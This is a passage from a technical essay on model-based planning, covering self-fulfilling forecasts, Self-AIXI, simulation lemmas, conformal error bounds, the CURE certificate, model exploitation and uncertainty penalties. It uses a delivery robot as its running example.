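Both forecasts are exactly right, but one of them results in 400 fewer deliveries. They score the same on standard measures of accuracy, because the average squared error of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. If the porter's help raised the success rate to only 80%, the good forecast would have an error of 0.16 and the bad one would still have 0.09. Developers who chose the predictor with the lower measured error would then pick the one that keeps the porter away.

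Retraining does not reliably find the better forecast. If the predictor starts at 55%, the porter comes, nine trips in ten succeed, and the forecast rises to 90%. If it starts at 45%, the robot stays on the known route. If the engineers then send it down the shortcut as a test, nine trips in ten will fail without a porter, and the forecast will drop to 10%. Trials could correct a false belief about the shortcut in the earlier examples, but here they confirm a forecast that is true only because the porters have seen it.

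The engineers can discover the better outcome by varying the forecast on the screen, for example by showing 90% on randomly chosen days. Let f(q) be the true success rate when the porters see a forecast of q. A forecast is accurate if f(q) = q, and this equation can have several solutions or none. When there are several, the engineers have to learn f to find out which one leads to the highest return. If the porters helped only with deliveries that looked likely to fail, a forecast below 50% would lead to a 90% success rate and any other forecast to 10%, so every forecast would be wrong.

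An agent's forecast of its own behaviour can be self-fulfilling in the same way. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between pressing a red and a green button, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other press is green with probability p, pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p), so it presses green only if p is above one third. An agent that starts out expecting red will press red twice, which makes its prediction correct but earns it only $5.

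This case violates the fourth assumption of their theorem, because the best single press is not part of the best pair. The agent could avoid the problem by choosing both presses together as one policy. Demski and colleagues doubt that a powerful agent could plan everything this way, since it would have to work out its response to every situation in advance.

Copies of an agent create a similar dependence. If ten robots with the same software face the same conditions, they will all enter the corridor at once. A predictor that assumes the other nine will stay put would fail to predict the resulting jam. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat their choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. Copies do tend to choose alike, whereas an agent choosing between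 a prize and a frog would be wrong to treat its choice as evidence of where the prize is. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should act on such evidence when its choice does not cause the others' choices.

### An agent that predicts its own policy

AIXI chooses an action by planning its best response to everything that might happen afterwards. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later behaviour instead of planning it. It has one predictor for its environment and another, its self-model, for its own actions. Each is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. For every available action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected return of taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected return, and the self-model learns from that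 choice. Retraining improved the card player in the earlier example in a similar way, by updating its forecasts to reflect its own better play. When Catt and colleagues compared simplified versions that a computer can run, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as it gains experience, under three conditions:

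- The true environment is among the hypotheses of the environment model.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is among the hypotheses of the self-model.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its behaviour must not fall much further short of the best possible after actions it rejects than after actions it takes. If a reward one step later counts 1% less, the shortfall may be only about 1% larger.

The second condition is hard to meet because Self-AIXI's policy depends on its self-model, so the self-model has to include a hypothesis about an agent that contains that same self-model. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that Catt and colleagues assumed this condition without constructing a set of policies that meets it. The paper constructs such a set using a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about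 what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle can answer at random. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it can't run one exactly.

Catt and colleagues only conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the third condition. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, nobody had shown that the condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. A pessimistic self-model could keep an agent of this kind away from a good action. Suppose the corridor ends at a lift, and the parcel arrives if the robot then calls the lift. The robot's self-model gives only a 10% chance that it will do so. Entering the corridor therefore looks worth 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the known route, so the robot takes the known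 route. At the lift, it would compare calling with not calling and choose to call. But it never gets there, so its self-model is never corrected. This can happen even if the robot's model of the building is perfect, because its false belief is about its own behaviour.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the third condition by making Self-AIXI act at random on a small fraction of steps. The robot then sometimes enters the corridor by chance, calls the lift, and corrects its self-model. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's return eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable, as long as its two models include the true environment and its own policy. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

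They also prove a result of this kind for AIQI, an agent with no world model that predicts its own future return directly. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step and the margin is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000. AIQI has to learn from its own behaviour, because if it learns from another agent's records, it ends up choosing the actions that worked best for that agent, which may not be the best ones for AIQI.

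These results apply to idealized agents with unlimited computing power, and they don't bound how long an agent will take to perform well. They also don't make the random actions safe. If the corridor has an open lift shaft, a robot that keeps entering at random will eventually fall in. The theorem compares the agent's return only with the best return still achievable from its current situation, so the robot still counts as optimal after it falls.

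## Testing the predictor on the decision at hand

An engineer deciding whether the delivery robot should take the shortcut doesn't need a predictor that is accurate about the whole building. It is enough if the predictor's possible errors about the two routes are smaller than the advantage it predicts for the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues built a test on this idea, which an agent can apply to each proposed action:

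1. Fix a reference action, such as the known route, including whatever the agent will do afterwards.
2. Compute the candidate's predicted advantage, Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀).
3. Find the largest error the predictor could be making about each of the two actions.
4. Take the candidate if its predicted advantage is greater than the two errors combined.
5. Otherwise keep to the reference action and, if the candidate still looks promising, gather evidence about it.

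If the errors are at most e₀ for the reference and e₁ for the candidate, then

J(π₁) − J(π₀) ≥ [Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀)] − e₁ − e₀.

The robot's predictor is exactly right about the known route but may be off by 0.10 about the shortcut. The shortcut's predicted advantage is 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the robot rejects the shortcut. If the predicted advantage were 0.20, the margin would be +0.10 and the robot would take the shortcut.

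The predictor's errors on both actions matter because they can point in opposite directions. Suppose one route succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and the predictor gives 50% for each. It is off by 10 percentage points on each route, but a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the worse route has a regret of 20 percentage points.

A refusal doesn't show that the candidate is worse. The shortcut's worst case is −0.05, but in its best case it is 0.15 better than the known route.

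Agents often estimate the predicted advantage from a limited number of simulated runs, so Zhu and colleagues also subtract an allowance for sampling error. More simulated runs reduce this allowance but don't change the predictor's own error. If the predicted advantage is smaller than the sampling allowance alone, the agent drops the candidate without testing it in real trials.

### How prediction errors become errors in return

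Engineers can usually measure a predictor's error over a single step more easily than its error over a whole plan. Suppose the shortcut has three stages and the predictor gives the robot a 0.90 chance of passing each one, so it forecasts a success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The true chances are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the true rate is 0.612.

| Stage | True chance of reaching it | True chance of passing | Predicted chance of passing | Predicted chance of success after passing | Contribution to the error |
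|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fire door | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.081 |
| Lift | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.036 |

Each stage's contribution is the product of the chance of reaching that stage, the error there, and the value the predictor assigns to passing it. The contributions add up to exactly 0.612 − 0.729 = −0.117.

Zhu and colleagues prove this for any task with a fixed number of steps. Let V and V̂ be the true and predicted returns from a given step onwards, r and r̂ the true and predicted rewards, and P and P̂ the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. Writing PV for the average of V over the next states, the difference at step t is

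Vₜ − V̂ₜ = (r − r̂) + (P − P̂)V̂ₜ₊₁ + P(Vₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ₊₁).

The last term is the same difference one step later. Substituting the equation into itself until the task ends leaves only the one-step errors:

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σₜ E[(r − r̂) + (P − P̂)V̂ₜ₊₁].

To turn this into a bound, let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ assign to any event. A one-step error can change the return by at most ε times the difference between the best and worst predicted returns from the next step. In the delivery task, that difference is at most 1 because the only reward comes at the end. Ten steps with errors of up to 0.01 each therefore give a total error of at most 0.10.

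The error can grow faster if every step earns a reward, because a wrong prediction at one step then affects all the later rewards. With exact reward predictions and up to 1 unit of reward per step, the bound over H steps is εH(H − 1)/2. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 49.5 out of a possible 100 over a hundred steps.

Researchers call a bound of this type a simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first one to Kearns and Singh, who published it in 2002. Their lemma covers tasks with no fixed end, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor d, where d is less than 1. If the reward predictions are exact and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in return is at most dε/(1 − d)².

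Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is far too pessimistic for long tasks. If d is 0.99 and ε is 0.02, the old bound is 198, although no return can be higher than 100. The old proof allows another 2% of the probability to go astray at every step, even after more than 100% has already done so. Lobel and Parr instead track the share on which the predictor and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

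1/(1 − d) − 1/(1 − d(1 − ε)),

or 66 in this example. They also construct a pair of worlds that differ by exactly this much, so nobody can improve the bound without using more information about the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how developers train the predictor.

A bound of 66 out of 100 would block almost every decision. The exact formula is more useful because it counts only errors in states that the policy reaches and weights them by their effect on the return. For the shortcut, these are errors in the corridor, at the fire door and at the lift, and a log of the known route contains no measurements of them. The 2022 survey describes a second version of the lemma that uses errors measured on recorded behaviour and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from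 that behaviour. For a completely new route, the penalty is so large that the bound is uninformative.

### Agents that replan

The test compares complete plans, but many agents replan after every step and so don't carry out the plan they tested. Zhu and colleagues therefore also give a version that tests one action at a time, comparing the reference behaviour with taking the candidate action once and then returning to the reference behaviour. They prove that an agent applying this test at every step does at least as well on average as the reference behaviour, provided the error bounds hold in every situation it might reach.

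This version can reject good plans. Entering the corridor and then turning back gains nothing, so the robot would never enter, even if going all the way through were best. To test the shortcut fairly, the engineers would have to treat the whole route as one candidate and make the robot stick to it.

### Setting the error bound from past cases

In most real settings nobody knows ε, but engineers can measure the predictor's errors in earlier decisions. Suppose a company has 99 past comparisons in which its robots tried both routes often enough to reveal the true advantage. The engineers sort the 99 errors in the predicted advantage by size and take the 95th smallest as their bound. If the next comparison is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 5%.

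Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. With n past cases and an accepted failure rate of α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 5% failure rate requires at least 19 cases.

A single bound for every decision is too strict for easy cases and too loose for hard ones. Zhu and colleagues let the bound vary by adding a score for how uncertain each case looks, such as the disagreement between repeated forecasts. They calibrate the amount by which the real errors exceed the score. The score doesn't have to be reliable, because a poor score only makes the calibrated correction larger.

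The 5% applies to all decisions, not separately to those the agent accepts. If the agent accepts one candidate in ten and harmful acceptances make up 5% of all decisions, half of the accepted candidates are harmful. This could easily happen with a planner, since the optimizer's curse makes overrated candidates more likely to pass. Engineers should therefore check the accepted cases separately, using past cases that the same planner selected in the same way.

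Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested whether a bound on a predictor's errors still holds when the planner starts to favour different actions. They used 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a fixed predictor of what its camera would show. They set the bound to cover 90% of errors on samples in which small movements were common, then tested it on samples in which large ones were common. The predictor was less accurate for large movements, and in the strongest version of the test the bound covered only 55% of errors.

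Mittal and Gupta corrected this by giving more weight to calibration cases that were more common under the new policy. They estimated the weights from the situations and actions alone, and coverage rose to 91%. But the correction relied so heavily on a few cases that the 500 calibration cases were only as informative as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five reduced this problem but lowered coverage to 84%. The calibration and new-policy samples also came from the same 192 movements. The method could not have corrected for a movement missing from the calibration data, because it would have had no cases to reweight.

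Using the bound can lead the robot to accept new routes, and its old decisions then no longer represent what it does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this feedback loop for an autonomous agent that keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. The right distance depends on how people move, and they move differently when the agent changes its distance. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some methods collect new calibration data under each policy and limit how much the next update can change the errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the existing data to account for how the agent chose its policy.

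### What the evidence costs

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of real trials a reliable decision requires. Suppose the known route succeeds half the time, and the shortcut succeeds with probability ½ + γ or ½ − γ. If a success is worth c, the shortcut's true advantage is +cγ or −cγ. The engineers want to accept the shortcut at least 95% of the time when it is better and at most 5% of the time when it is worse.

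The minimum number of trials follows from relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Separating acceptance rates of 95% and 5% requires a total relative entropy of at least 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65, and each trial adds at most 16γ². The test therefore needs at least 2.65/(16γ²) trials, whatever the value of c.

No method can do better than this limit, but an ordinary one needs more trials. The last column below shows roughly how many trials it takes if the engineers accept the shortcut when more than half of its trips succeed.

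| γ | Minimum number of trials | Trials needed when counting successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 1,657 | 6,800 |

Halving the difference between the routes roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell which is better. But when the difference is small, choosing the worse route also loses little per trip. Engineers could then reasonably keep the robot on the known route, unless it makes so many trips that the small losses add up.

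Sharing evidence between decisions can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In one simulation, Zhu and colleagues sampled each of the world's eight combinations of situation and action 83 times, for a total of 664 samples, and used the results to bound the predictor's error for every possible policy at once. This was enough for 200 later comparisons. Testing each comparison separately to the same overall standard would have taken 350,400 samples, partly because every additional test adds a chance of a mistake, so each test has to be stricter.

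The saving depends on the world being small. In a world with 16 situations, four actions, four steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, an audit needs about 15,700 samples of each situation-action pair, or about a million in total, by Zhu and colleagues' formula. It needs that many to be sure of certifying a true advantage of 0.6, even if the predictor is perfect. Running the two policies side by side about a thousand times would settle that one comparison. Nobody could list all the situations for a robot with a camera or an agent on the web, so the realistic choices there are direct trials or calibration on past cases.

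### Results on tool calls

Zhu and colleagues first ran the test in 240 small simulated worlds that they had not used for development. An agent that accepted every candidate with a positive predicted advantage made a harmful choice in 5.1% of 11,520 decisions. With the test, the rate fell to 0.3%.

The researchers then applied it to the tool-call benchmarks where always following the Qwen predictor had done so badly. The agent's own tool call was the reference, and the predictor's revised call was the candidate. The predictor scored the difference between the two calls several times, and the average was the predicted advantage. They used 20% of each benchmark to calibrate the error bound and the other 80% for the results. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are percentages of tasks completed.

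| Rule for accepting revisions | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Always | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.8 |
| If the predicted advantage is positive | 65.4 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| If it passes the full test | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 91.6 |

Qwen3-8B, another small model, had similar results. It averaged 74% without the predictor, 51% when it always followed the predictor and 92% with the test. GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, averaged 85% on its own.

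Most of the improvement came from comparing each revision with the agent's own call. Subtracting allowances for error added another seven points to the mean and helped most where the predictor was least reliable. On BFCL v4, accepting every revision with a positive predicted advantage was still worse than ignoring the predictor, which gave a success rate of 69.1%. Subtracting only the allowance for sampling error brought the rate to 69.8%, while subtracting only the allowance for the predictor's error brought it to 76.4%. Simpler rules did less well. The best of them, which accepted a revision when the predictor's repeated outputs agreed, averaged 80%, as might be expected if the predictor sometimes repeats the same mistake.

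The agent accepted about 58% of revisions under the full test. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmarks, which is the most favourable condition for this method. The experiment doesn't show how a bound calibrated on one set of tools would perform on another.

### CURE: a certificate based on error and support

Calibration requires past decisions with known outcomes for both actions, but most logs record only the action taken. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) calculate a certificate from such a log. Their method, CURE (certify, upweight, rollout and explore), is for predictors that generate a video of each action's predicted outcome.

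For a planner's choice and an alternative action b, the certificate is

predicted advantage over b − (error × lack of support).

To estimate the error, Kim and colleagues compare predicted and actual results on recorded clips kept out of training. They ignore any error that is the same for all actions in a scene, because it can't change which action looks best.

If a share p of the training clips show the planner's action and a share q show action b, the lack of support is √(1/p + 1/q). Suppose 10% of the trips in the delivery robot's log use the shortcut, 90% use the known route, and the error is 0.02. The lack of support is 3.3, so the certificate subtracts 0.02 × 3.3, or about 0.07, from the predicted advantage. A predicted advantage of 0.20 would pass. If only one trip in a thousand used the shortcut, the certificate would subtract 0.63, and the same prediction would fail. If the planner's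 action never appears in the data, p is zero and the deduction is infinite.

A decision passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover well enough. An untried alternative could still be better than a decision that passes.

The researchers tested this in five settings:

- a simulated ball that the agent kicks towards a goal line while a gust pushes it sideways
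- a simulated arm that pushes a block onto a target
- the same arm reaching for a point, with no block
- a simulated robot that pushes blocks across a table
- real video of the table-top task, where a separate model had to estimate the results of actions the robot hadn't taken

In each setting, most training clips showed a default action. The share showing other actions was 25%, 5% or 0.5%, which Kim and colleagues call high, partial and low support. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

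In simulated table-top pushing, 22% of decisions passed the test. The pass rate rose with support, from 4% at low support to 25% at partial and 37% at high support. Decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. For the arm pushing a block, the averages were 0.07 and 0.38.

Video quality didn't predict which decisions were good. When the researchers instead trusted the 22% of decisions whose videos best matched the real ones pixel by pixel, those decisions had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. In one example, a sharp video showed the arm's tip reaching its target, but the action failed in reality. A blurred video with a faint double of the arm led to the best available action. These results are direct evidence for the warning in Wang and colleagues' survey that realistic output can conceal errors about cause and effect.

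The certificate is a useful but imprecise guide to regret. Across all the table-top decisions, its correlation with regret was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. Part of this correlation came from differences between trained models. Within a single model, it was −0.40, while the correlation between pixel quality and regret was about zero. The certificate also worked for CogVideoX-2B, a much larger video generator, where regret was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the others.

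### Repairing the predictor after a failed test

The obvious remedy for an action with too little support is to try it. Kim and colleagues gave several methods a budget of 300 new clips in the table-top task at low support, then retrained the predictor.

| Source of the new clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions sampled from the planner, which stays close to past behaviour | 0.41 |
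| More of the same recorded behaviour | 0.38 |
| Actions about which the predictor is least certain | 0.38 |
| Actions that the predictor ranks best | 0.34 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| Actions with the least support | 0.29 |

Splitting the collection budget evenly did almost as well as CURE's rule here because nearly every action lacked data. When the budget had to cover several levels of support, an even split needed 900 clips to match CURE's result with 600.

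Engineers may not need new data if the log contains at least a few examples. At partial support, giving more weight to rarely recorded actions during training lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and focusing the weights on the planner's preferred actions lowered it to 0.14. At low support in the same task, neither change made a noticeable difference.

Extra computation helps under similar conditions. Considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced one predictor's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 at partial support, but left the standard predictor's regret at about 0.75 at low support. Zhang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in their analysis of the robot planner that searches over video clips. More candidates reduce the loss from searching too coarsely, but the term for the predictor's error stays the same.

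Averaged over four of the five settings, the full CURE procedure had a regret of 0.39 at low support, 0.18 at partial support and 0.11 at high support. The unrepaired predictor had regrets of 0.69, 0.26 and 0.13. The closest competitor, which used ten predictors and scored each action by a cautious estimate, had 0.43, 0.24 and 0.13.

Another approach is to retrain the predictor on the results of the actions the planner chooses. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert recordings of a task. The planner is given the first and last situation in a recording and works out its own sequence of actions. A simulator runs those actions, and the researchers add the results to the training data. After several rounds, the predictor has been trained on the true results of many plans it had mispredicted.

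The tests involved pushing a T-shaped block, moving through a maze and getting past a wall. Of the two planners tested, one adjusts its actions step by step to improve the score, and the other samples many plans and keeps the best. The table shows success rates before and after retraining.

| Planner | Block | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its actions, plans once | 54% → 52% | 24% → 14% | 10% → 18% |
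| Adjusts its actions, replans | 76% → 76% | 68% → 88% | 80% → 80% |
| Samples plans, plans once | 78% → 90% | 90% → 62% | 74% → 54% |
| Samples plans, replans | 92% → 92% | 90% → 96% | 82% → 90% |

The predictor's original developers reported 74%, but Parthasarathy and colleagues got only 32% when they repeated that test. Retraining never hurt these planners when they replanned, but it made some single plans much worse. On the block task, the original predictor had made larger errors on the planner's actions than on the experts', and retraining corrected this, as intended. Smaller errors on planned actions therefore didn't reliably lead to better plans.

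A variant that needs no simulator did better. It shifts each recorded situation and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the predictor's error, and trains the predictor to still forecast the recorded outcome. With the step-by-step planner and replanning, success rates rose to 92%, 94% and 94%. The training makes the predictor less erratic but adds no evidence about what the altered actions would do. It assumes that small changes make little difference to the outcome, which is false at the edge of a lift shaft, where a slightly longer step can cause a fall.

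After any of these repairs, the engineers have to rerun the test, because the old error bound applies to the old predictor. If they calibrate on past cases, they must use cases that were left out of the retraining.

### What the certificates assume

All these methods assume that the evidence resembles the decision at hand. If the building's managers start locking the fire door, a bound based on last month's trips no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues can allow for gradual change by adding the largest possible drift to the error bound, but only if someone knows how large that is.

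CURE's certificate also assumes that the logged outcomes of an action match what would happen if the agent chose the action itself. At the loading bay, the porters opened the door often, so the log contains many examples of the action, and the forecast of 96% matches the log exactly. There is no measurable error to subtract, so CURE would approve the door over a known route that succeeds 80% of the time, although the robot would deliver only 60% of its parcels through the door.

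Engineers have to measure the outcome they care about. A bound on the error in predicted pixels or pressure-pad readings doesn't limit the error in the predicted number of parcels delivered unless someone can show how the two errors are related.

A certified advantage is also an average, so a route that delivers more parcels overall can still fail on a particular trip, and a rare failure may be worse than the score reflects. An engineer who cares about the worst case has to include it in the reward or test for it separately.

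Finally, the trials are practical only if failures do tolerable harm. Engineers can accept losing a few dozen parcels to find out whether a corridor is passable, but they can't run 67 trials of an action that might destroy the robot or erase a customer's only records.

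## Restricting the plans the agent may choose

As well as testing each candidate plan, engineers can restrict the planner in advance so that it avoids the kinds of plan the predictor is most likely to overrate. For example, they could stop the delivery robot from planning more than five steps ahead, or from taking any route unlike those in its log. Every such restriction also rules out some good plans.

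### Why almost every imperfect predictor is exploitable

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define model exploitation as a reversed preference. A predictor is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A predictor can be wrong without being exploitable, for example if it underestimates every route's chance of success by the same amount. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that, on a large set of policies, an inaccurate predictor is unexploitable only if it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same return. "Large" here means that the set includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities.

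Suppose the robot picks at random among three routes. The known route succeeds 50% of the time, the shortcut 60% and the goods lift 70%. The predictor's only mistake is to give the shortcut 65%, so it ranks the three routes correctly. It still misranks two policies that mix them:

| Policy | Known route | Shortcut | Goods lift | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.590 | 0.605 |
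| B | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.588 | 0.608 |

For any policy, one direction of change raises the true return fastest, and one raises the predicted return fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the predicted return but lowers the true return, so the predictor ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. The predictor avoids this error only if the two directions always agree. Return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout one small region of policies, they agree everywhere, and the predictor ranks every policy correctly.

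Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best. But the theorem proves only that a reversal exists, and the reversal may be too small to matter. In the example, the agent does worse by two parcels in a thousand when it chooses B over A.

If the robot had to commit to one of the three routes, the predictor's mistake would do no harm. But a short list is not always safe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with only two policies, adapted here to a robot that earns 1 unit per step for as long as it works. One policy never damages the robot, and the other breaks it permanently with probability δ at each step. The predictor swaps the two policies' effects. Each of its one-step probabilities is off by at most δ, yet it rates the harmful policy higher however small δ is. The researchers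 found no simple condition for identifying which finite sets of policies are safe, and they doubt that one exists.

### A safe planning horizon

Small reversals may be tolerable, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues count a reversal only if the predicted and true differences both exceed some tolerance ε. Under this definition, planning over a short enough horizon rules out reversals.

Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the predictor's largest one-step error for any situation and action. By Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, the error in any policy's return is at most

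B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal larger than ε on both sides needs two errors that add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must be larger than ε. That cannot happen if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. The example of the machine that might break shows that the formula cannot be improved. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe policy is worth 11 and the harmful one 10. The predictor swaps these values, so the agent loses exactly 1. Planning twice as far with the same tolerance would require a predictor more than four times as accurate.

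The agent's loss can exceed the tolerance. With the same δ and horizon, a predictor could assign a value of 10 to two policies that are really worth 11 and 9.2. A planner that chose the worse one would lose 1.8. To keep the loss to 1 or less, the planner would have to act only on predicted advantages larger than 1.

A bigger practical difficulty is that δ covers every situation and action, including those missing from the log. If the predictor is completely wrong about one action in one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps in this example. Engineers can use the formula to see how quickly the risk grows with the horizon, but they can rarely measure δ.

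### Short predicted sequences

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies for simulated robots on many short predicted sequences instead of a few long ones. Each sequence starts from a situation the robot has actually been in and runs for only a few steps, so prediction errors have little time to build up. The robot keeps collecting real data throughout training.

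On a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a strong method without a predictor did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the sequences gradually from one step to 15. One-step sequences kept much of the benefit, 200-step sequences did worse, and 500-step sequences were too inaccurate to learn from. Predicted returns tended to be lower than real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher.

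*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how predictions over long sequences go wrong. In its example game, a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a small moving bullseye. The predictor sees one image at a time, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else. The version with the lowest possible one-step error draws a bullseye wrongly, then continues from its own flawed image, which is unlike anything in its training data. This leads to more errors, and whole targets tend to vanish within a few steps. Another version makes the same mistakes when given real images but recovers from them, because its training included flawed images. Engineers can therefore sometimes lengthen the usable horizon without improving one-step accuracy.

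An agent that predicts only a few steps needs another way to value what comes afterwards, so it usually adds a learned estimate of the return from the last predicted situation onwards. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. Predicting fewer steps therefore makes the agent rely less on the predictor and more on the estimate, which can also be too high.

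Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that long predicted sequences can work better than short ones, contrary to the usual advice, when agents learn from a fixed log and cannot make new trials during training. The researchers let each sequence run until the predictor's uncertainty exceeded the highest level found in the log, which often took 64 to 512 steps. The average score on 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping was 80, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100. When they stopped sequences at a stricter uncertainty limit, the 90th percentile of the log, the score fell to 23 because the agents greatly overestimated later returns. Janner and colleagues' robots could correct such overestimates through real trials, which probably helps explain why short sequences worked for them.

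An agent that predicts only a few steps ahead can also miss danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) describes a reward under which the best policy never violates a safety rule, but the result assumes that the agent can detect danger within the steps it predicts. A robot that predicts three steps ahead but needs five to stop will detect a lift shaft too late to avoid it.

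### Penalties for uncertainty

Engineers can also let the planner consider any plan but mark down the ones whose outcomes are uncertain. They train several copies of the predictor from different starting points and measure how much the copies disagree. If r is the predicted reward and u is the disagreement, the planner maximizes

r − λu,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the copies' forecasts for the shortcut average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while those for the known route average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 0.60 and the known route 0.49, so the robot takes the shortcut. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.48, and it still does. With λ = 2, they are 0.30 and 0.46, and it stays on the known route.

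Two methods from 2020 made this approach popular. MOPO subtracts the penalty at every step, and MOReL ends a predicted sequence with a large penalty once the copies disagree too much. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, MOPO averages 70 on the 12 running and hopping datasets. VIPO, the best of the newer cautious methods, averages 84, slightly more than the 80 Ni and colleagues reached without a penalty.

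They also added penalties of different strengths to their own method:

| Penalty strength λ | Average score, 12 running and hopping datasets | Average score, four maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

The effect of the penalty varied widely around these averages. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but in the mazes even the weakest penalty ruined performance. Ni and colleagues chose their main settings by testing finished policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. An engineer who cannot safely try the robot's new plans cannot choose λ this way.

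Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of caution with two slot machines. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time, and the copies' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second. With a strong enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. An agent with no penalty briefly tries the second and then settles on the better one, so it loses little if the second turns out to be worse. A strong penalty can therefore keep an agent from discovering a better option, just as a self-confirming belief kept the delivery robot off a good shortcut. But the agent with no penalty does well only because a losing play costs little and does no permanent harm.

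### Errors that the copies share

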